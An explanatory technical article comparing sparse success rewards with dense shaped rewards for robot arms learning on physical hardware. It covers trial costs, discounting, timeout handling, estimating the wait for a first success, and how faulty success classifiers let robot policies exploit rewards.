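# Sparse Success Rewards and Dense Shaped Rewards for Robots That Learn on Real Hardware

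## Two kinds of reward and the cost of a physical trial

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After the machine acts, it receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase future rewards. A robot arm has no built-in score like a video game's, so an engineer has to write the reward. That choice affects how long the arm takes to learn, how well it eventually does the task and how many hours people spend helping it.

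Most rewards for robot arms follow one of two designs. A sparse binary reward has two values, typically 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else. A dense reward varies from step to step, so the arm gets feedback before it succeeds. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, tried both on the same task, in which a Sawyer arm pushes a USB plug into its socket. An alignment error of 1 mm can make this insertion fail every time, and the arm must also push hard enough to overcome friction.

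Their binary reward came from the cable itself:

r = 1 if the electrical connection is live, 0 otherwise.

The simplest dense reward for the same job is

r = −(distance from the plug to its seated position).

The table applies both to four positions of the plug. The starting height is the one in the experiment; the other distances are illustrative.

| Position of the plug | Distance to seat | Binary reward | Distance reward |
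|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, above the socket | 50 mm | 0 | −50 |
| Lined up just above the opening | 12 mm | 0 | −12 |
| Jammed against the casing, 3 mm to one side | about 10 mm | 0 | −10 |
| Fully seated | 0 mm | 1 | 0 |

The binary reward is the same in the first three rows, so it gives the arm no reason to prefer one over another. The distance reward encourages the arm to move down from the start, but it also scores the jammed plug higher than the one that is about to go in, and policies can exploit errors of that kind.

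The dense reward that Schoettler and colleagues actually used was more elaborate:

r = −100·‖x − g‖₁ − 0.002 / (‖x − g‖₂ + ε) − 0.1·f

Here x is the position of the gripper, g is the target, f is the vertical force and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The force term changes sign after insertion to reward pressing down. In the formula as printed, the middle term becomes more negative as the plug approaches the target. With distances in metres, a very small ε and the plug straight above the target, the sum of the two distance terms would be highest about 4.5 mm above the target. This may be only a misprint, but such mistakes are easy to make in a reward with three terms.

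A shaping term is a part of the reward that an engineer adds to guide learning, and the standard example is distance to the goal. Ibarz and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, treat the binary outcome as the most basic description of a task and anything more informative as shaping. A shaped reward often includes the success reward too. For example, the hand-written rewards that *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, takes from a standard simulation benchmark typically combine distance terms with a success bonus. Dense rewards can also come from a trained model that estimates progress from camera images. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, warn that a poor estimate can lead the arm to states that only look correct.

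Some rewards are non-zero at every step and are still sparse. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses +10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. The penalty lowers the total reward for slow attempts, but it doesn't indicate progress because it is the same whether the plug is 50 mm or 1 mm away.

### How one reward reaches earlier steps

The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In the binary version of the USB task, it received the gripper's position and the vertical force, and it output a small movement up to ten times a second. An episode is one attempt, from the reset above the socket to success, failure or the time limit. A new policy has not yet been trained to choose movements that work, so the algorithm adds randomness to its movements, which is called exploration.

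The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones given less weight. A reward received t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for a successful insertion adds about 0.90 to the return if it comes after 10 steps and about 0.37 if it comes after 100, so even a binary reward favours a quick insertion.

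To judge a single movement in the middle of an episode, the algorithm trains a second network, the critic, which estimates the return to expect from taking an action in a given state. Each update moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that followed and a′ the action that the policy would take there. Suppose the arm has just seated the plug for the first time. The last movement earned 1 and ended the episode, so its target is 1. The movement before it earned nothing but led to a position worth 1, so its target is 0.99; the one before that gets about 0.98, and the movement thirty steps before the end gets 0.74. After enough updates the estimates rise steadily on the way to the socket, and the policy can follow that rise although nobody wrote a distance into the reward.

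A critic trained on a binary reward learns something close to the probability of success. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves a version of this for episodes that yield only a success label at the end. In that setting, one-step updates recover the probability of eventual success at every earlier moment. *π∗0.6* (2025), on a large pretrained robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, sets its rewards so that the network predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large negative value for failed episodes.

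With one-step updates, value spreads backwards one movement at a time, so the algorithm has to revisit the same success many times. To do this, it stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer. Learning from such stored data, including data produced by an older policy or a person, is called off-policy learning. In the insertion experiments in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) made 40 learning updates from stored data for every step of the robot, and replayed the transitions with the largest prediction errors more often. They also mixed in n-step returns, which add up n actual rewards before adding the critic's estimate, so that a single update can spread the value of a success n steps back.

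None of this helps before the first success. If the buffer holds only failures, every target under a 1-or-0 reward is zero, so the critic learns to predict zero everywhere and can't show the policy which actions are better. Ibarz and colleagues compare the extreme case to looking for a needle in a haystack. A dense reward avoids this blind search because nearly every movement changes the distance to the socket, and therefore the reward.

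### What a trial costs on hardware

In simulation, a long search mostly takes computing time. A simulator can run orders of magnitude faster than real time and in many copies at once, and it resets itself. A physical arm makes one attempt at a time, at the speed of its motors. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024) reports a rig that took about five seconds per action and completed 125,402 actions in 7.25 days of running before the hardware failed.

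Failures use up a good part of that time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint travel and human interventions for every attempt by a small home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back out. In a first ten-minute session, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could run to the 48-second limit and took up 56% of execution time. In later sessions totalling 51 minutes, failures took up 27% of execution time under one scheduling rule and 36% under another. These are small samples, and the policies had already learned the task from demonstrations. An untrained policy searching for its first success would spend nearly all its time on failures.

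After each attempt, somebody or something must pull the plug out and put the arm back. For some tasks, the reset is as hard as the task itself. An arm learning to screw on a bottle cap, for example, needs the cap unscrewed each time. Ibarz and colleagues recall two projects, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, in which people reset the trials by hand and stopped after fewer than 1,000 because their backs began to hurt. Training without resets avoids this work but can take more data. In a simulated object-moving task from *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the algorithm needed roughly 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without, even with exact object positions and a hand-written reward. The policies trained without resets also did badly when tested from other starting positions.

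Wear costs money and changes the task. Schoettler and colleagues found that their USB adapter became smoother with use and therefore easier to insert, so they replaced it periodically. Testing two rewards one after the other without replacing the adapter would give the second an advantage. In a grasping project that Ibarz and colleagues describe, worn fingers cut a policy's performance by 5% within 800 grasps. The walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet, and dust from the wooden floor changed their grip.

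Exploration can also break hardware. Uncorrelated random movements are jerky, which can damage gearboxes and motors. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors on its walking robot. Partly for this reason, a person usually stays nearby. According to Ibarz and colleagues, most robot learning experiments as of 2021 had used one robot with one operator watching it closely. Published results may understate the burden of running trials, since *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) observes that many projects picked tasks with easy resets and easy success detection, or had people reset the scene and judge success.

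The distance reward also requires a way to measure the distance. A simulator already contains the position of every object, but on a bench researchers have to supply it. Zhu and colleagues list motion-capture cameras and a sensor attached to a door among the devices that earlier projects installed. Insertion experiments often avoid the problem by fixing objects in place. In the physical experiment of Vecerik and colleagues, the clip was rigidly attached to the gripper, so the joint angles gave its position, and the researchers supplied the position of the socket. The distance is then easy to compute, but it is only as accurate as the stored socket position. In the experiments of Schoettler and colleagues, a simple hand-written controller that steered towards such a stored position seated the USB plug in every trial when the position was exact and in 60% of trials when it was off by 1 mm.

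A binary reward is quick to write for the USB plug, but the robot may fail hundreds of times before its first success, and each attempt takes time, wears the hardware and requires a reset. A dense reward shortens the search, but its weights are rarely right the first time, and testing new ones takes another training run. Trying every combination of three values for each of three weights takes 27 runs. At an hour and a half per run, that is about 40 hours of robot time, without repeating any runs to rule out luck. An off-policy algorithm can recompute the rewards of old transitions under a new formula if the buffer holds the measurements the formula needs, but those transitions still come from a policy trained on the old formula.

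Engineers can tune the weights in simulation first, which Ibarz and colleagues recommend because it is faster. The result then depends on the simulator's physics. In early simulated training, the Open Ant earned high rewards by rapidly jittering its feet, a motion the real robot could not reproduce.

### Speed, final quality and human work

Rewards can be compared by how fast the robot learns, how good the final policy is, and how much human work the setup takes, and a reward can do well on one measure and poorly on another. In the USB experiments, the dense reward helped a policy learning from scratch make more early progress, but Schoettler and colleagues found that it made the full insertion harder, possibly because the extra terms gave the policy competing goals. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan and colleagues (2024) gave their robots a constant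 penalty per step until they reached the goal. The resulting policies beat those trained on dense rewards, even when policies were scored by the dense reward.

A success rate after a fixed training time measures how fast a system learns. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, report that after eight minutes of training, their system AutoSERL seated a plug in 50 of 50 tests, against 0 of 50 for an earlier system, SERL. SERL might well have learned the task with more time, but the test does not show what success rate it would eventually have reached.

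Final quality also has more than one measure, including success rate and speed. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a binary reward to train an arm to insert a memory card. The arm succeeded in every test and averaged 4.8 seconds, while a policy that only imitated human examples succeeded 29% of the time and averaged 8.3 seconds.

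Papers report human work less consistently than any other quantity. The reported training time for the memory card task is 1.5 hours. People also spent about five minutes collecting images to train a success detector, then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations of a person making the robot do the task. During training, an operator watched and took over when the arm went wrong. This amount of work may be reasonable for a laboratory with one robot and a patient student, but less so for a factory with forty arms.

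### Two places to put human knowledge

That memory-card experiment is typical of sparse-reward training in practice. The reward is binary, and the robot also gets a lot of help. *E2HiL* (2026) describes leading real-robot methods as relying increasingly on people who step in during training. Other projects start from demonstrations or a hand-written controller. Vasan and colleagues, though, had four real robots learn reaching tasks from scratch, using camera images, in two to three hours. But a robot is much more likely to reach a target by chance than to insert a connector that tolerates less than a millimetre of error.

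The help a robot gets during training can matter more than the type of reward. On the USB plug with the socket position known exactly, learning from scratch succeeded in 28% of tests with the dense reward, and in 16% or 44% with the binary one, depending on the algorithm. When the policy learned on top of a hand-written controller, the dense reward reached 100% and the binary one 88% or 100%. Each figure rests on only 25 tests, but the controller changed the success rate far more than the choice of reward did. The contrast between AutoSERL and SERL also suggests that help matters more. Both learned from binary rewards, but SERL had 20 demonstrations and AutoSERL had one. AutoSERL used its demonstration to steer the arm back on course during training, and switched this guidance off once the policy could do the task with little of it.

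A comparison of sparse and dense rewards is usually a comparison of two ways to supply human knowledge. An engineer who writes a distance term and a colleague who guides the arm through twenty insertions are both supplying the location of the socket. The distance term, including any mistake in it, becomes part of what the policy is trained to maximise. The guided insertions influence what the arm tries first, but the reward is still given only for a live connection.

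## Writing a binary success reward

A binary reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so an engineer first has to decide what counts as success. Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted when it sat fully in its slot with the locking clips still open, which made it easy to pull out for the next attempt. In their USB task, where the arm picks up a loose connector and plugs it in, success also required the gripper to let go. Vasan and colleagues required a simulated arm to be almost still when it reached its target. Without that condition, an arm that swung through the target would also have counted as a success.

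The engineer must also decide what reward to give on the other steps and what ends the episode. The table compares four versions, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps.

| Reward | What ends the episode | Return, success at step 25 | Return, success at step 100 | Return, no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the step that completes the task, 0 otherwise | success | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 on every step at the goal, 0 otherwise | only the time limit | 64 | 23 | 0 |
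| −1 on every step before success, 0 at success | success | −22 | −63 | −87 |
| 1 at success, −1 at failure, 0 otherwise | success or failure | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.13 if the time limit counts as failure |

The first version, the terminal 1, rewards the arm for finishing the task, and the discount factor makes finishing sooner worth more. The second rewards it for reaching the goal and staying there, so an arm that seats the plug and pulls it out again loses reward. This suits a task such as holding a part in position. For an insertion, it wastes robot time. At ten steps a second, an arm that succeeds at step 25 spends another 17.5 seconds holding the plug in place.

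The third version, which Vasan and colleagues gave their robots, is called minimum time. Without discounting, its return is simply minus the number of steps taken, so it favours speed even when γ = 1. With discounting, it ranks attempts exactly as the terminal 1 does, as long as only success can end the episode. For success at step T, the return is

−(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ),

which at γ = 0.99 equals 100·γ^T − 100. That is the return of the terminal 1, multiplied by 100 and shifted down by 100. Learning can still differ. Under −1 per step, a critic that starts near zero lowers its estimate for each movement the arm tries, which makes untried movements look better. Under the terminal 1 the estimates stay at zero until the first success.

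A penalty for failure, as in the last version, encourages caution. If hovering above the socket earns 0, an attempt that ends in either +1 or −1 has a positive expected reward only if it succeeds more than half the time. With a penalty of 10, it has to succeed 91% of the time. An untrained policy succeeds far less often, so it may learn to stay away from the socket. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late failures. A penalty of 1 subtracts 0.78 from the return at step 25 but only 0.13 at step 200, so a policy that is going to fail anyway gets a higher return by stalling.

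### What the discount factor pays for speed

With γ = 0.99, success at step 25 is worth about twice as much as success at step 100. Luo and colleagues used lower values, between 0.96 and 0.985, with limits of 100 to 200 steps on most tasks. At the 0.97 they used for the memory card, success is worth 0.47 at step 25 and 0.048 at step 100, a ratio of nearly ten. They credit discounting for policies that finish tasks faster than the human demonstrations.

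The same preference can work against reliability. Suppose the arm can either push the plug in quickly, succeeding half the time at step 25 and otherwise jamming it permanently, or align it carefully and always succeed at step 100. At γ = 0.99, the fast policy has an expected return of 0.39 and the careful one 0.37. At γ = 0.97, the fast policy would have the higher return even if it succeeded only 11% of the time. Luo and colleagues describe their objective as maximising the probability of success, which is strictly true only when discounting is negligible or all successes take equally long. Their policies still succeeded in every test, so the fast way was apparently also reliable on those tasks.

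In one of their tasks, a robot whips a single block out of a Jenga tower. Every episode runs for 20 steps, and a person judges the result at the end. The reward always arrives at the same step, so discounting shrinks every success by the same factor and doesn't favor faster ones.

### When adding a constant changes the task

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if episodes have a fixed length. Over 200 steps at γ = 0.99, for example, adding c raises every return by 86.6·c whatever the arm does. If success or a safety stop can end the episode, the arm's behaviour affects how many times it collects c, so adding c can change which policy is best.

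The baseline reward in the next table is 1 for success, which ends the episode. The episode also ends if the arm presses hard enough to exceed a force limit. One of the last two columns adds 0.1 to every reward, and the other subtracts 0.1.

| Behaviour | Original return | With +0.1 per step | With −0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats the plug at step 25 | 0.78 | 3.1 | −1.5 |
| Hovers for 200 steps | 0 | 8.7 | −8.7 |
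| Trips the force limit at step 3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The bonus and the cost each encourage behaviour that nobody intended. The arm does best by hovering when it gets the bonus, and by ramming the casing to end the episode at once when it faces the cost.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trace the problem to the convention of treating a finished episode as if it received zero reward forever after. If the reward at every step is positive, ending the episode forfeits future reward, and if it is negative at every step, ending the episode avoids further penalties. They studied rewards learned from demonstrations, and their smallest example has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal, receiving rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 for the two moves. Going back from the second position gives a reward of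 about zero. At γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 0.77, but a route that goes back once and repeats the first move returns 1.06, so the learned reward favors the detour.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the opposite problem termination bias. It appears when a task can end in several ways and only some of them are successes, as with almost any task on a physical arm that has a force limit or a workspace boundary.

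One remedy is to penalize the stop. With a reward of −1 per step, the discounted penalty for never finishing is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99 and 33 at γ = 0.97. A stop penalty of exactly that size makes tripping the limit as bad as never finishing. The arm then gains nothing by triggering the stop, and any attempt with some chance of success still has a higher expected return than hovering. If a stop risks damage, the penalty should be higher, though this makes the arm more cautious near the socket.

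The failure penalty in *π∗0.6* has a similar purpose. An open reimplementation, OpenTau's *RECAP Training on pi0 policy*, sets it to 1,000. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, an episode that fails immediately scores below any success that takes fewer than 1,000 steps.

Another remedy is to continue the episode through the reset. When their arm ran out of time, Vasan and colleagues moved it to a new starting position, left the target where it was, and applied the usual penalty of −1 per step for the time the reset would take. In their example, the time limit is 100 steps and a reset takes 20, so an arm that times out three times and then succeeds after 25 more steps has a return of −385. The arm therefore gains nothing by ending an attempt early. Safety stops could be handled the same way.

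### Time limits in the critic's update

A time limit stops the attempt, but the plug is still where it was, and the arm could have carried on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the critic these targets:

r, if success, failure or a safety stop ended the episode

r + γ·Q(s′, a′), in every other case, including a timeout.

The second line lets the critic estimate what would have happened after the timeout. Treating the timeout as a true ending removes that estimate. Suppose time runs out when the policy is 40 steps from seating the plug. With the terminal reward of 1, the last movement should have a target of about 0.67 but gets 0. With the minimum-time reward, it should have a target of about −33 but gets −1, the same as a movement one step before success.

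The critic is trained on the same position with the correct target at other times, so it learns a mixture of the two. The mixture shifts during training because where the arm runs out of time depends on its policy at that point. This is especially bad with a replay buffer, where the older transitions go out of date. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When they treated timeouts as endings, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. With the corrected target, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

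A grid is very different from a robot arm, but *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports clear gains from the same correction on simulated walking robots. It also notes that people often overlook this setting or leave it undocumented. The setting usually depends on whether the code uses one "done" flag for both cases. An engineer should check this before blaming the reward for a failed run.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. If a production line moves the part away after ten seconds, a timeout is a failure and the first target is correct. The policy and the critic then need the remaining time as an input, since the same position is worth less with one second left than with nine. Pardo and colleagues simulate a driver stuck behind a queue of cars, who earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward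 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. A policy given the remaining time learned when the risk was worth taking, while a policy without it could only learn fixed behavior for each position.

### Small extra costs

With only a terminal reward of 1, nothing the arm does on the way to success affects its return except how long it takes. If the arm can open and close its gripper while moving, it can do so all the way to the socket without penalty. Luo and colleagues describe their reward as binary, but their system, HIL-SERL, adds a small penalty for gripper actions on tasks that involve grasping. The settings they list for those tasks still give the reward simply as a binary classifier. The memory-card task doesn't need the penalty because the card starts in the gripper.

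Such a penalty has to stay small compared with a discounted success. In the USB pick-up task, Luo and colleagues used γ = 0.98, and the trained policy took 6.7 seconds, or about 67 steps. A success at that point is worth 0.26. If the arm closes the gripper at step 20 and opens it at step 67, a penalty above roughly 0.28 per action would outweigh the success after discounting, and the best policy would be to leave the connector on the table. Even a much smaller penalty can cause problems. Before the first success, the penalty is the only difference in reward between one movement and another, so an arm without demonstrations would learn to stop grasping.

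Adding the gripper penalty means the reward is no longer strictly binary, but it still counts as sparse, as it would with a constant penalty per step. One way to check whether a reward is sparse is to compare two failed attempts of equal length. If one receives a higher reward because it came closer to success, the reward is guiding the arm and is no longer sparse.

Rewards for stages of a task fall between sparse and dense rewards. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a general model for scoring robot videos, uses a base reward of −1 per step and 0 at success for tasks with one stage. For tasks with two stages, the reward is −2 per step in the first stage and −1 per step in the second. The change in reward indicates that the arm has reached the second stage, but not how close it is to finishing either stage.

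### When the success check is wrong

A binary reward leaves fewer terms to exploit, but the arm can still exploit the check that decides between 1 and 0. If a camera-based classifier wrongly reports success on 1% of frames that show failure, and its errors are independent, then 63% of failed 100-frame episodes earn a reward (1 − 0.99^100). With 200 frames, 87% do. Keeping the share below 5% over 100 frames requires an error rate of about 0.05% per frame.

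The classifiers in HIL-SERL had accuracies between 95% and 99%. Those figures combine false positives with missed successes, so they don't give the false-positive rate. If that rate were 3% per frame and errors were independent, a classifier would reward 95% of failed 100-frame episodes, and the policies could hardly have learned as well as they did. The real errors were probably rarer on the frames that mattered, or clustered together, since consecutive frames look much alike.

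When a success classifier's false positives cluster in one kind of state, they reward fewer failed episodes at first than scattered errors would, but the arm can learn to repeat them. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot on four insertion and assembly tasks with a binary reward, and they note in *PAKT* that partly inserted states are common with memory cards. If the classifier mistakes a half-seated card for a finished insertion, it will do so every time. The critic then passes value from that position back to earlier states, as it would from a real success, and the policy learns to stop there.

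In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL group) measured this kind of exploitation. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a wrong-object failure meant opening the upper drawer instead. Robometer's success test ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. It fired on 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues then trained policies in simulation with Robometer's success probability as the reward and ran them on a Franka arm for 120 trials per condition.

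| Policy on the Franka arm | Correct drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's success probability | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's true completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate rose under both rewards, so an engineer who watched only that number would have missed the problem. The model's overall accuracy also made the problem hard to see. In simulation, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. The reward in this experiment was a probability. Converting it to a strict 1 or 0 would remove the gradations, but would still reinforce the mistake if the wrong drawer passed the threshold more often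 than the right one.

The usual remedies depend on the kind of error. For isolated errors, the engineer can require several positive frames in a row. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1% per frame, requiring three in a row reduces the share of falsely rewarded 100-frame episodes from 63% to about 0.01%, with a short delay. A higher threshold also helps. Johannsmeier and Narang give the reward only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. If the threshold is too high, the classifier misses real successes, and the arm gets no reward for seating the plug.

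Correcting repeatable errors requires different evidence. Luo and colleagues collected extra images of states that fooled their HIL-SERL classifiers and added them to the training data. A physical signal, such as the live USB connection that Schoettler and colleagues used, avoids the ambiguity of a camera image. If neither is practical, a person can label each episode at the end, as in the Jenga task, or check a sample of the rewarded episodes during training.

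## Estimating the search for a first success

With a sparse reward, an arm learns very little until it succeeds by chance, so an engineer should estimate how long that will take. Suppose the untrained policy succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The average wait for the first success is then 1/p attempts. The chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, so the number of attempts that suffices with 95% probability is

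n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

The table assumes 20 seconds per attempt, including the reset.

| Success probability | Average wait | Wait that suffices with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 attempts, 3.3 minutes | 29 attempts, 10 minutes |
| 1% | 100 attempts, 33 minutes | 299 attempts, 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 attempts, 5.6 hours | 2,995 attempts, 16.6 hours |

The average is a poor guide to when to give up. About 37% of searches take longer than average, and an arm with p = 1% that has already failed 100 times still needs 100 more attempts on average. One success is also rarely enough to learn from. At p = 1%, collecting ten successes takes 5.6 hours on average if the policy doesn't improve in the meantime.

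The engineer usually has to guess p from the geometry or measure it. Suppose random movements land a plug anywhere in a 20 mm square with equal probability, and it goes in only if it lands within a 1 mm square. Then p is 1/400, or 0.25%, before allowing for tilt or friction. Real exploration doesn't spread so evenly, so measuring p is better. If the untrained policy fails n times without a success, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Fifty failures take 17 minutes and rule out a success rate above 6%, but they are too few to distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

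### Ten goal hits in 20,000 steps

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether learning would succeed. They counted how often an untrained policy, which drew its actions from a normal distribution, reached the goal in 20,000 steps. They repeated the count at several time limits on two kinds of simulated task, a two-joint arm reaching for a target and a cup catching a ball on a string, and then trained 30 runs at each limit. Learning went better at the limits where the untrained policy had reached the goal more often, and they judged an average of ten times in 20,000 steps to be enough.

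They estimated that at this rate about one mini-batch in eight would contain a success. A mini-batch is the random sample of stored transitions that the algorithm uses for one update, and theirs had 256 transitions. Ten hits in 20,000 steps means that a fraction 0.0005 of the transitions reach the goal, so

P(at least one success in the batch) = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^256 ≈ 0.12,

or one batch in 8.3. The size of the replay buffer cancels out, because a buffer of 100,000 transitions would hold about 50 hits, which is the same fraction. A larger buffer does give the critic more varied successes. With one update every two steps, the critic gets a batch containing a success about every 17 steps, which is less than a second at 25 steps per second.

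Insertion tasks can fall far short of this. If attempts last 150 steps, 20,000 steps contain about 133 attempts, so ten successes correspond to a success rate p of about 7.5% per attempt. At p = 1%, the expected number of successes would be 1.3, and only about one batch in 60 would contain a success.

Vasan and colleagues then applied the rule to their four physical robots and trained each one five times. The hit counts in the table are also averages over five runs. The movement times are calculated from the number of training steps and the control rate, and exclude resets and battery charging.

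| Robot and target | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Movement time in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 arm, red shape on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 1.1 hours |
| Franka arm, bean bag on a table | 3 s / 6 s / 30 s | 12.6 / 13.0 / 7.8 | 0.7 hours |
| Create mobile robot, green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 1.25 hours |
| Vector mobile robot, its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 4.4 hours |

The paper reports 1.1 hours for the Franka, which doesn't match its 60,000 steps at 25 per second. The Vector took longer than the two to three hours given in the abstract.

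All four robots learned their task, and each had a time limit that gave more than ten hits. This supports the rule as a sufficient condition, but it doesn't show that a robot with three hits would fail. The threshold also depends on the settings. For example, Vecerik and colleagues' algorithm replayed surprising transitions more often, which let it learn more from each success.

Studies of language models also find that early successes matter. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on a puzzle in which the right action was rare. They used the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one win to predict which runs would learn that action. A run had even odds of learning it when that number was about 35. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a problem that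 the initial model never solved, and all four failed to learn. Two of them estimated the value of intermediate steps by continuing from them, which gives no information if every continuation fails. All four methods learned once the initial success rate was about 20%. The exact thresholds probably don't transfer to robots, which often reuse a stored success many times.

### Choosing the time limit

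A longer time limit gives random movements more time to reach the target, but an arm stuck in a useless position can stay there until the reset. A shorter limit resets it sooner. On the Franka, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave similar numbers of hits, while a limit of 30 seconds gave about 40% fewer. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the time limit. With their minimum-time reward, tuning the limit doesn't change the task, because the episode continues through the reset.

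Their count of hits per step leaves out the time spent on resets. On the Franka, 20,000 steps are 800 seconds of movement, divided into at least 267, 133 or 27 attempts under the three limits. If every reset took 10 seconds, each hit would take about 4.6, 2.7 or 2.3 minutes, including resets. The 30-second limit would then give the most hits per hour, and so the shortest wait for the engineer. It would still give the fewest hits per step, which determine how often the critic learns from a success.

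A test before training could go as follows:

1. Choose the control rate, exploration noise, starting positions, time limit and success check that training will use.
2. Run the untrained policy for 20,000 steps, and record the hits and the total time, including resets. The movement alone takes 13 minutes at 25 steps per second and 33 minutes at 10.
3. Review every hit on video, because a faulty success check can make a hopeless search look promising.
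4. If there are fewer than ten hits, try other time limits or easier starting positions and count again.

### Learning speed and final quality

A slow search may still be worthwhile if it leads to a better policy. Vasan and colleagues tested this on the simulated two-joint arm, with a large target and a small one. They trained 30 policies with each of three rewards, using the same algorithm and settings throughout.

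| Reward | Value at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, minus the distance to it elsewhere | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | on reaching the target almost at rest |

Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat slower with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also varied most between runs. The ranking changed in tests of the final policies over 500 episodes each. The minimum-time policies reached the large target about three times as fast as the others and the small one about twice as fast, and they stayed inside the target longer. They also scored as well on the guiding reward as the policies trained with it when the target was large, and better when it was small.

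But the three setups differ in more than the reward. Only the minimum-time version required the arm to be almost still at the target, which may explain why its policies stayed there longer. The other policies had trouble meeting that condition when tested on the minimum-time task. The experiment shows that the minimum-time setup as a whole worked better for this task, but it can't separate the effect of the −1 reward per step from that of the stopping condition.

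The hardware comparison was much narrower, covering only the UR5 and Franka arms and only the guiding and minimum-time rewards. The guiding reward also differed from the one in simulation. It measured how much of the camera image the target filled, with more weight near the centre. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and kept the target in view longer. The two mobile robots were trained with the minimum-time reward alone, and no physical robot was trained with the contact reward. None of these tasks involved pushing one part into another, so they provide little evidence about insertion.

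### Starting closer to the goal

If the expected wait is too long, the engineer can make success more likely without changing the reward. Engineers usually do this with human demonstrations, but easier starting positions can also help. In the geometric example above, starting the plug close enough that it lands within a 5 mm square raises p from 0.25% to 4% and cuts the average wait from 2.2 hours to about 8 minutes.

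The arm must still learn to succeed from its normal starting position. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) worked backwards from a single finished state. Its algorithm took short bursts of random actions from that state and trained the policy from the resulting positions. It kept the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, because a policy that always fails gets no reward and one that always succeeds has little left to learn. It then took more random actions from those starts, gradually moving further from the finished state.

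They tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm with a binary reward. When training used the full range of starting positions from the beginning, the arm placed a ring on a peg about 10% of the time and turned a key in a lock 2% of the time. Nearly all of these successes started with the ring already on the peg or the key almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, the arm succeeded from a wide range of distant positions.

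The method assumes that the algorithm can put the robot and the part in any chosen state, which is easy only in simulation. On a real robot, a person could seat the plug once and record the arm's position. A simple controller could then pull the plug out by 2 mm, 5 mm and so on before each attempt. Random actions must also be able to take the robot and the part from the goal back to the normal starting states, so if the connector latches, that controller or a person would have to release it.

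### Training only the subtask that fails

In a long task, a few unreliable steps can make complete successes rare. If a robot performs three subtasks with success rates of 90%, 30% and 30%, it completes all three about 8% of the time, so it receives a reward for the whole task about once in 12 attempts. If it practises one of the difficult subtasks separately, it succeeds about once in three attempts, and each attempt is shorter.

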